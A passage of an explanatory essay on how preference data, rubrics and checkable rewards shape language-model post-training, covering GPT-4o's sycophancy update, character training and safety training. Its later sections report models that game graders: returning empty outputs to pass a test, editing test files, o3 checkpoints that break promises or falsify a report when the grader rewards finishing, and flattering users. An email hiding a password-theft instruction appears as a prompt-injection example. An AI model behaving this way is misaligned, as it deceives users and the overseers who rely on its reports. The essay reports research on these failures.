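Suppose the judge gives the recorded choice a probability of 60% without a rubric, for a margin of 0.41. A rubric counts as helpful if it raises the probability to 80%, for a margin of 1.39, and as misleading if it lowers the probability to 30%, for a margin of −0.85. DPO then trains the rubric writer on pairs of helpful and misleading rubrics, and the judge learns to ignore rubrics it classifies as misleading. Unlike the rubric writer in Rubric-ARM, this one is given both answers before it writes, so its criteria are not set in advance.

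C2, which uses rubrics, learned more from the same preferences than a judge without them. Both trained on 5,000 comparisons. When both started from Qwen3-8B, C2 chose the better answer 87.8% of the time on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, compared with 81.3% for the other judge. Written criteria can therefore help a model learn from preferences, as well as replace them.

C2 learned its rubrics from comparisons in UltraFeedback, which *Rubric-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) classifies as AI feedback. The preferences behind those rubrics therefore did not come directly from people. Rubric-ARM's initial training also used UltraFeedback, along with other public collections.

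*Rubric-ARROW* comes closest to the arithmetic in the medical example. It trains a rubric writer and a judge on preference pairs, but the judge marks each answer separately, and the reward is the weighted average of the marks. Yes-or-no marks often leave two answers tied, so Jiang and colleagues instead use the judge's probability of "yes" minus its probability of "no". A 95% probability of "yes" gives a mark of 0.9, and a 60% probability gives 0.2. Nothing in the criteria, weights or marks shows that the system learned them from preference pairs.

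Other methods for writing rubrics need no preference labels. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) collects answers from a stronger and a weaker model and checks how often each model meets a criterion. If the stronger model passes 90% of the time and the weaker one 40%, the criterion has an "edge" of 0.5. The method chooses the draft rubric with the highest average edge, adds missing requirements, and removes any criterion with an edge below −0.1. It assumes that the stronger model's answers are better, as Ai2 did when it built preference pairs for Olmo 3.

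Tkachenko and colleagues report that their rubrics agreed with expert-written ones 9% more closely than those from the best alternative automatic method. They used human judgment to test the rubrics, not to train the system that wrote them. Human judgment may still have influenced the rubrics indirectly, since the stronger model's developer may have trained that model on human preferences.

### Checklists against reward models

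Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared rubrics directly with reward models. They had the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a checklist for each of 130,000 requests that real users had sent to chatbots. The same model scored every answer from 0 to 100 on each item, averaged over 25 attempts. Programs also checked some items, such as whether a certain word appeared.

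The team then used the weighted scores to pick the preferred answer in each pair, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, it picked the preferred answers using one of two existing reward models, Skywork or ArmoRM, or using the same AI judge without a checklist.

| Who or what chose the preferred answer | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
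| No further training | 75.0 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 73.8 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| AI judge alone | 73.0 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist, with AI judge and programs | 77.3 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three benchmarks test whether an answer meets explicit requirements, and checklists won on all three. The other two test general requests. Skywork won clearly on length-corrected AlpacaEval and very narrowly on Arena-Hard. The paper's title is too broad for its results, which favour checklists for precise instructions and a good reward model for general appeal.

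Checklists also predicted preferences less well than the reward models they beat in training. RewardBench tests whether a model can identify the preferred answer. Checklist scores were right on 80.7% of its hard chat questions and 71.4% of its safety questions, compared with 89.9% and 93.0% for the Skywork reward model. A checklist can therefore teach a model to follow instructions without closely matching what people prefer.

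As with Olmo 3, no person compared the answers used in the DPO stage, although the stage resembles training on human preferences. The only direct human contribution to the criteria was an item that the researchers added to every checklist. This item, which carried the maximum weight, required answers to address the request without needless material and to match its tone.

### Lawyers' comparisons against lawyers' rubric scores

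*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two kinds of judgment on people instead of models. The participants were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven came from large US law firms and the rest through the data company Snorkel AI. The 30 tasks included drafting a summary of a credit agreement and finding weaknesses in a motion. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

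For each task, a lawyer either scored three versions of a document with the rubric or compared them in pairs. To have a standard of quality that did not depend on either method, the team had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate versions, which differed in depth, precision, completeness and three other qualities.

| Result | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
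| Judgments that favoured the version meant to be better | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Comparisons did better on all three measures. The correlation exaggerates the difference between individual judgments, because pooling votes makes a modest advantage look large. With about 17 votes on each pair, lawyers who judged independently and were each right only two times in three would still produce a correct majority more than 90% of the time. The rubrics often failed to separate the versions, and about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

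Much of the lawyers' advantage came from length. The better version was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again after Claude had rewritten the weaker version to be longer. They chose the excellent version 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

If length helps the longer version as much as it hurts the shorter one, its effect is half that drop, or 13.3 percentage points. The lawyers would then choose the excellent version about 57% of the time at equal length. This is a little above the 54.2% for rubrics, though the two figures come from different sets of pairs and the follow-up did not repeat the rubric scoring. Length may also reflect real quality in legal work, since a longer memo can cover more exceptions.

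The result therefore favours comparisons for these tasks and rubrics, but by an uncertain margin. It concerns evaluation only, because the team did not train a model on either kind of judgment. The lawyers also applied criteria that other people had written, and a rubric they wrote themselves might have matched their choices more closely.

### Standards and preferences

One view is that a rubric differs fundamentally from a choice between two answers, because its author states a standard and can give a reason for every mark. A reward model's score means little by itself, but a mark such as "did not recommend a safe dose" makes sense without comparison to another answer. Anyone can dispute that mark by checking the medical facts, without asking how many people liked the answer.

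Rubrics can also make correctness checks stricter. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning steps in mathematics even when the final answer is right. Objecting to an invalid step doesn't seem to be a preference in the same sense as liking a friendly tone.

The opposing view is that a rubric is a preference written down in advance, because facts alone do not settle its criteria and weights. In the medical example, scientific evidence can support the claim that 150 mEq is safer than 780, but it cannot determine whether a clear explanation should have a weight of 0.7 or 0.3. Once the weights are set, the rubric ranks any two answers, apart from ties, so its author has in effect chosen between them before reading either.

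Both views are right about some criteria. To test whether a criterion carries human preferences, one can ask whether the reward would change if people liked different things. A criterion about tone would probably change, while one about the safe dose would stay the same. In Rubric-ARM, any criterion could change, even one that looks factual, because the rubric writer learns to write whatever criteria reproduce the recorded choices.

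Even a rubric that reflects human preferences may reflect them poorly. The checklists matched recorded preferences less often than reward models did, and the lawyers' rubric scores gave a different ranking from their comparisons. Replacing comparisons with rubrics can therefore change what a model learns, even if the same experts supply both.

### Three definitions of preference data

These distinctions lead to three ways of counting:

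- **Narrow:** people compared or rated answers, and the developer trained a reward model or ran DPO on those judgments.
- **Middle:** the narrow definition, plus comparisons by AI models and any rubric writer or judge trained to reproduce recorded preferences.
- **Broad:** the middle definition, plus every other reward that depends on a judgment of quality, including expert-written rubrics and AI judges with no special training.

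| Source of reward | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A generative reward model trained on HelpSteer3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rubric-ARM and C2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rubrics written by physicians or derived from reference answers | No | No | Yes |
| Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists | No | No | Yes |
| Unit tests and answer keys | No | No | No |

The broad definition probably counts too much, because it includes factual criteria that have little to do with preference. Mehta and Chen instead group "verifiable or rubric-graded rewards" together as a standard part of post-training. Using their grouping to measure the decline would put a physician's rubric in the same category as a unit test.

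An invented developer shows how much the definition matters. In its first year, half of its reinforcement learning prompts and half of its computing go to a reward model trained on human comparisons, and the other half to checkable tasks. A few years later, it divides them as follows:

| Source of reward | Share of prompts | Share of computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and answer keys | 40% | 80% |
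| A reward model trained on human comparisons | 10% | 2% |
| Rubrics and judges learned from comparisons | 15% | 5% |
| Other rubrics and AI judges | 35% | 13% |

| Definition | Prompts, first year to later | Computing, first year to later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 50% → 10% | 50% → 2% |
| Middle | 50% → 25% | 50% → 7% |
| Broad | 50% → 60% | 50% → 20% |

Preference data's share of computing falls under every definition because this developer spends most of its computing on long, checkable tasks. Preference data's share of prompts falls by four fifths under the narrow definition but rises under the broad one.

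The same ambiguity affects real models. R1's helpfulness reward came from an AI model's comparisons, so it counts under the middle definition but not the narrow one. DeepSeek later graded general requests with rubrics, so those requests count only under the broad definition, unless the judge had itself learned from comparisons. Part of the apparent decline between the two models is therefore a change in the form of judgment, from comparisons to rubrics.

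In the "verifiable" first stage of *Nemotron 3 Super*, too, the prompts scored by the reward model trained on human comparisons count under the narrow definition, while the rubric-graded instructions count only under the broad one.

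## Style, tone and safety in released models

A common claim is that checkable rewards now teach models to solve problems, while preference data mainly governs style, tone and safety. One way to test this is to examine faults in released products that companies have traced to a particular reward. These cases support the claim fairly well for style and tone, although the preferences often come from AI models instead of people. The claim is weaker for safety, where developers now rely heavily on written policies and AI graders.

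### Why style needs a judge

A program can check whether code compiles and runs, but not whether an answer took the right tone or asked a clarifying question at the right moment. In *Behavior Rewards*, the programmer leerob recommends having an AI judge score answers against a written description of the desired behaviour, but warns that such rewards are easy to overdo. Rewarding politeness, for example, can produce "groveling filler".

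In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and asks which is better. A program could confirm that both poems are short and mention a goldfish, but those checks would score them equally. Most people can pick a favourite, even if they couldn't write a better poem or explain their choice.

Lambert argues in *Beyond “Just Style”* that style is part of what makes information useful, in reply to critics who used to dismiss RLHF as mere style transfer. Lambert illustrates this with two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, the first given after imitation training and the second after DPO. The first answer is four plain paragraphs. The second has similar information but is much longer and breaks the material into numbered points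 with bold labels. Someone studying the subject might learn more from the second, but someone who wanted a quick definition would have more to skip.

Lambert thinks preference training lengthens answers because the average rater, judging quickly, finds a longer answer more thorough and trustworthy. Some of the added length helps people. Starling Beta, a chat model from March 2024, gave longer answers after training with a reward model and rose ten places on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers, although its developers had used AI feedback to train it.

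Improving a model's style can also weaken its other skills. Lambert quotes a note from Alibaba's Qwen team that DPO improved its models' results with human raters but lowered their benchmark scores. For Olmo 3, Ai2 passed over the versions that did best on AI-judged chat tests and released one with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

### Character training without human comparisons

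Developers also give a model a consistent personality. The RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character* defines character training as post-training that shapes the manner of a model's responses rather than their content. Anthropic first used it in 2024, for Claude 3, to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The company considers it more than a product feature, because a model's traits affect how it reacts to new and difficult situations.

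Character training uses comparisons, but people need not make them. Lambert, in *Lecture 13*, quotes an interview in which Amanda Askell of Anthropic explained the company's early method:

1. Askell wrote descriptions of traits that the model should have.
2. The model invented questions that people might ask and that were relevant to a trait.
3. It wrote several answers to each question.
4. It ranked its own answers by how well they fitted the trait.

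Askell described this as working "without any human data", though it is still a preference stage. People supplied the traits, and Anthropic's researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. The model's rankings may also reflect human preferences learned in earlier training.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of such a method. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including humorous, loving and malicious ones. To make preference pairs, they prompted a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to play the persona and marked its answers as preferred. The rejected answers came from the model being trained, which had no such instructions. After DPO on these pairs, each model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the team trained it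 to imitate both sets of text.

The results could differ greatly in tone without differing in substance. When a user asked where to buy steroids, all three versions declined to help. Meta's original Llama 3.1 8B answered "I can't help with that," the caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, and the sarcastic one joked about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger.

The team also measured which traits each model tended to express. For each of 25,000 responses, it told a model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, then had an AI judge guess the choice. Before training, the trait rankings of the three models, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, had an average pairwise correlation of 0.44. After training on the same persona, the correlation was 0.87. Training based on a short written description thus overrode much of the difference in manner left by the three companies'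 own training.

GLM-4.5-Air was both teacher and judge in this test, so it may have judged each trait by the same interpretation it taught. The models were also small, at 4 to 8 billion parameters. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a developer can set a model's tone through preference pairs that no person has compared, though it doesn't show which personality users would want.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

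Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that accidentally made ChatGPT more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

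OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, researchers tested many small changes separately and then combined them. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored every answer on whether it was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked it.

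The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

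The company ran several kinds of checks before the release:

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No result given | They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |
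| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model | The measures lacked the detail to reveal the problem |

OpenAI judges trials with users by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The trial therefore measured users' approval of a model trained partly to win that approval, a weakness it shared with the new reward. The expert testers' doubts were the only warning from outside these metrics, and OpenAI later called its decision to release the model "the wrong call".

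OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let personality problems block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and trial results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. It says the company would instead give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and offer a choice of default personalities. These remedies kept human preferences in training and called for more user feedback, collected and interpreted differently.

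### What the GPT-4o case leaves open

The two accounts don't establish how much each change contributed. OpenAI presents its explanation as an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". It didn't publish the reward weights or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data, so people outside the company can't tell whether the new signal was small.

Changes that pass tests separately can cause problems when combined. In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model could give a frank answer or a flattering one. A score based only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback would be 0.4 for the frank answer and 0.8 for the flattering one.

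| Reward used in training | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing signals only | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Existing signals, with thumbs as 10% of the total | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Existing signals after some other change | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Both changes | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The frank answer wins after either change alone and loses after both. Since removing either change would fix the problem, it makes little sense here to assign a percentage of the fault to the thumbs signal. OpenAI's description of changes that "had looked beneficial individually" is consistent with this pattern, but also with other explanations.

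It is also unclear how new the thumbs data was. OpenAI's first account describes it as part of how the company teaches its models, while the second describes the reward as an addition in this update. OpenAI doesn't say where its primary reward signal came from. If it came from a reward model trained on human comparisons, one kind of preference data had been limiting the effect of another. The case is therefore strong evidence that rewards for pleasing users can alter the tone of a major product, but it doesn't show whether human preference data as a whole makes models more sycophantic.

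Many users were fond of GPT-4o's manner even without the April update. When GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, users protested so intensely that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within about a day, as Lambert recounts. A second attempt to retire the model, in February 2026, caused another backlash. Users' attachment to a model's personality can evidently matter to a company as much as a benchmark score, and some users will want a different personality from the one that suits the average user.

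Sycophancy also persisted after the incident. In *31 posts tagged “ai-personality”*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study that used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The study found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier looked for signs such as praise out of proportion to an idea's merit, so these percentages depend on an AI model's judgment.

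### A reward for nerdiness

OpenAI traced a later fault in style much more precisely. Its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company found the increase while investigating complaints that the model was overfamiliar.

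The main source was a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles users could choose. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, these mentions were about 78 times as common in the Nerdy style as elsewhere. OpenAI also compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for the answers with creatures.

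The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy style, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that style. OpenAI had also used its models' answers as examples for later models to imitate, and it found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before these changes, so the company added an instruction to avoid mentioning creatures when the model is used in its coding product.

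This is better evidence about cause than the accounts of the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI compared the scores that a single reward gave to answers on the same task. OpenAI doesn't say whether human comparisons, an AI judge or something else produced those scores, but the case shows that a narrow reward for style can have wide effects, whatever its source.

### Complaints about prose and conversation

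Neglecting style also seems to have visible effects. In January 2026, users told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied (Search Engine Journal, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*). He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) adds that complaints about the prose had been arriving for weeks.

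Altman's explanation is about how OpenAI divided its effort. It doesn't show that checkable rewards made the model's prose worse, or that more human comparisons would have prevented this. GPT-4.5 was also a very different product. Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* describes it as a lightly trained model with slightly better prose that OpenAI withdrew because it was too slow and uneconomical. Some of the difference in writing may therefore have come from the underlying model.

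OpenAI had a similar problem in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of confusing responses, unproductive loops and tasks that the model abandoned too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the experience could be better. Altman wrote that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in coming releases.

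The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most user feedback on the model was negative. Mowshowitz writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If so, the use of AI graders in training may be part of the cause. OpenAI has not published Astra's mix of rewards, so this is an outsider's inference from the model's behaviour.

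Preference training can itself make prose dull. Interconnects, where Lambert discusses the problem at length, gives several reasons:

- Developers balance style against helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other aims, and style is among the hardest to measure.
- They train for the average user, although people disagree about good writing, so unusual voices lose out.
- Companies often pay the people who create training data by the item, which discourages them from spending time on a rich or complicated answer.
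- Models learn to stay neutral on sensitive subjects, while much of the best writing has a clear opinion.

These are the judgments of someone who trains models, and Lambert offers no controlled experiment to separate them. But they give good reason to doubt that bringing back more human comparisons would fix the prose, because raters who prefer answers they can absorb quickly would teach a model to write that way.

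People have praised Moonshot's Kimi K2 models for their creative writing, and Lambert sees the models as a sign of careful work on data or training. In Moonshot's published recipe, K2 scores its own answers against rubrics. This is evidence that good prose doesn't require human comparisons at every step, but it is weak because the recipe doesn't show which part of the training improved the writing.

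Developers also have little financial reason to fix the problem. Lambert writes that no company is ready to give up skill in mathematics or code for slightly better prose, and people will never read most of the text that agents produce. Poor writing can therefore persist even when a developer knows how to improve it.

### From comparisons to policies in safety training

Safety training began to move away from human comparisons before checkable rewards became common. In 2022, Anthropic trained an assistant on human comparisons of how helpful and harmless its answers were. That December it introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and also compares answers for preference training. Under one principle, which Lambert quotes, the model checks whether an answer encourages violence, which replaces many separate judgments by raters.

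A written policy can also specify more than whether to refuse. NVIDIA built safety examples for the imitation stage of *Nemotron 3 Super* by sorting prompts into types of response. The sorting used each prompt's safety category and other labels, along with small classifiers that look for signs such as a risk of self-harm or hidden malicious instructions. Depending on the type, the right response might be to:

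- offer support, such as the number of a helpline;
- refuse and briefly explain why; or
- answer the harmless part of the request and ignore the rest.

A model that could only help or refuse would do badly if a user asked it to summarise an email containing a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Under the third option, the model should summarise the email and ignore the instruction.

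NVIDIA then followed deliberative alignment, an OpenAI approach in which a model reasons about safety rules before it answers. For each prompt, NVIDIA first prepared short reasoning about why the request might be unsafe and what limits should apply. It then used that reasoning to generate an answer of the chosen type. A moderation classifier removed answers that still looked unsafe. *Nemotron 3 Super* does not describe people comparing two answers at any step in this process.

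OpenAI has also moved beyond a simple choice between answering and refusing. When it launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it said the model had become better at "safe completions", which Fortune (2025) describes as helpful answers that leave out anything that could contribute to harm. Scoring such an answer requires judging both its usefulness and its risks, and a program that only detects refusals would not flag an answer that is safe but useless.

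NVIDIA further trained Nemotron 3 Super with reinforcement learning in two safety environments. One aimed to reduce over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. The other trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. To create them, NVIDIA repeatedly modified harmful prompts to attack an early version of the model and kept the versions that often succeeded.

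The two environments test for opposite failures. A model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak but fail the over-refusal tasks. Together, the environments partly substitute for human raters, who might mark down both a dangerous answer and a needless refusal. NVIDIA does not explain how it graded answers in these environments.

### What people still add to safety

NVIDIA's safety training still used human comparisons through the reward model, whose judgments were also guided by written principles. It is unknown how much the comparisons added, because *Nemotron 3 Super* reports no results for safety training without the reward model, and its main results table has no safety benchmark.

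Human preference data may help shape the tone of a safe answer. In the steroid example from Maiya and colleagues, a policy can settle that the model should not help, but it may leave open whether the refusal should be curt, gentle or sarcastic. Tone matters for safety too, because someone who feels insulted by a refusal may ignore the advice that comes with it. Developers can set the tone with a written character, as Maiya and colleagues did, but they need human feedback to find out how people respond to it.

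Users and testers can also find problems that a developer failed to test for. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, yet none of the tests OpenAI required for a release measured it. The company had also not prioritised the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had grown over the previous year. OpenAI later linked the model's behaviour to emotional over-reliance and risks to mental health, so the failure was one of safety as well as tone.

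Lambert argues that a specification is only as good as the company's effort to make its model follow it. Outsiders can't see how much effort a company makes, and two companies with similar specifications may train very different models. In the GPT-4o case, the written rule was right and the automated tests looked good, but some people who talked to the model before its release noticed that something was wrong.

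## Whether checkable rewards avoid the faults of human judgment

Checkable rewards keep several faults of human raters out of the training signal. OpenAI trained its flattering GPT-4o update partly on users' thumbs-up clicks, but flattery does not help a model pass a unit test. A program that checks a sum gives no extra credit for a long or confident answer. However, a test is only a stand-in for what somebody wanted, and training pushes the model towards passing the test even where the two differ.

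### Passing a test without doing the job

Suppose a shop wants a program that removes duplicate addresses from its mailing list. A developer turns this into a training task with a single test, which checks that no address appears twice in the output. A program that always returns an empty list passes the test, even though it loses every address on the list.

A second test, which checks that every customer still appears once, closes this gap. But the developer has to think of it in advance, or notice the empty lists during training and fix the task. A person comparing two outputs would probably have rejected the empty list without needing a rule.

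A model may return the empty list because it has picked up a narrow habit, such as returning less data when a task is hard, or because it has worked out what the grader checks and writes whatever satisfies it. Researchers call the second tendency reward-seeking, which OpenAI defines as a model representing its grader and acting on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking can raise a model's score on any graded task, while the narrow habit helps only on tasks that resemble the mailing list.

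### Random errors and exploitable errors

Every grader makes mistakes, and a few exploitable mistakes can do more harm than many random ones. In a hypothetical example, the mailing-list task has two graders. The first has a complete set of tests but runs on faulty machines that reverse one verdict in five at random. The second runs only the test for duplicates. At the start of training, 99 of every 100 responses from the model are real attempts at the task, and the other is an empty list. Of the real attempts, 40% succeed and the rest leave some duplicates in.

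| Grader | Wrong verdicts at the start | Average reward for an honest attempt | Average reward for an empty list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete tests, random reversals | 20% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Duplicate test only | 1% | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The first grader is wrong 20 times as often, but training on its verdicts still favors correct programs, which earn 0.8 on average, over incorrect ones, which earn 0.2. If e is the share of verdicts reversed at random, the gap in average reward between correct and incorrect answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. This slows learning but does not reverse its direction unless e exceeds one half.

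The second grader is 99% accurate at the start of training, but it rewards empty lists, so the model learns to return them. The grader's accuracy falls as empty lists become more common. Once they make up half of the answers, half of the verdicts are wrong. A developer who measured accuracy only at the start would have chosen the wrong grader.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* provides good evidence that training can tolerate imperfect grading, although the graders it tests are AI judges applying rubrics, not unit tests. The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks, each time with a different AI judge supplying the rewards. Three stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the trained models on other tasks.

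Training with a cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each comparison. Its grading cost 98.8% less than grading by the three reference models would have. A judge's agreement with the reference models did not reliably predict which judge would train the best model. On one set of medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 as the judge and 0.37 with GPT oss 20B, although GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference models more than Grok 4.20 did.

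On the hard medical questions, two judges, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B, agreed with the reference models about equally well, each with an F1 score (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best models, but Qwen3 8B got worse when it graded its own training. A third judge, LFM2 24B, agreed much less with the reference models, scoring 0.54, yet Qwen3 8B still improved somewhat when trained with it.

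These results fit the idea that the kind of error matters more than the number, but the study did not examine which errors the judges made. One possible explanation is that a model grading itself overlooks the faults it commits. Self-grading does not always fail, since DeepSeek reports using it for V4. The reference models may also share some of the cheap judges' biases, in which case a trained model could exploit them without losing points in the final evaluation.

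### From cheating on tests to following the grader

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, suggests that when a model learns tricks for passing bad tests, the damage can spread beyond those tests, so repairing them may not be enough. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite the study as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. The models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

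Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. The training prompt presents the shortcut as acceptable, so a model that takes it is no longer disobeying instructions. This reduces the conflict between what developers ask for and what they reward, but Højmark and colleagues note that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

Their own study asks whether reinforcement learning makes a model care more about its grader. This is hard to observe, because a model that wants to help and a model that wants a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader:

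1. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader and another authority want opposite things. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared their code. If each copy tends to write what its documents say the grader likes, the model is following the grader.

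The documents described only what people and graders wanted, not how an AI model behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. Describing both sets of preferences also mattered, because a model that learned only the grader's taste might reasonably assume that users shared it and follow it to help them.

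The team first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. It had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the intended authority in most tests. The exception was the version trained to please users, which seemed to favour the grader slightly in three of four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and this version was closer to users than the original was.

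They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so none of these checkpoints was the o3 that customers used. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints increasingly favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When two of the other authorities conflicted, the results changed comparatively little from one checkpoint to the next, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular.

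List comprehensions are harmless, so the team repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. In the new documents, either the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, though it needed that tool for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

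| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap in ln(p / (1 − p)) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that the model's honesty depended on the grader, although that would still be good news for a developer whose grader always detects lies. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

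Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by changing the test files. In short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15. Training on rewards computed by a program can apparently lead a model to follow a grader's preferences even when no person rates its answers, though the size of the effect differed greatly between these two models.

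The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Most tasks were also short and simple. More importantly, the study has no matching run with a reward model trained on human preferences. It is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that checkable rewards increase it more than human preferences do.

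### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

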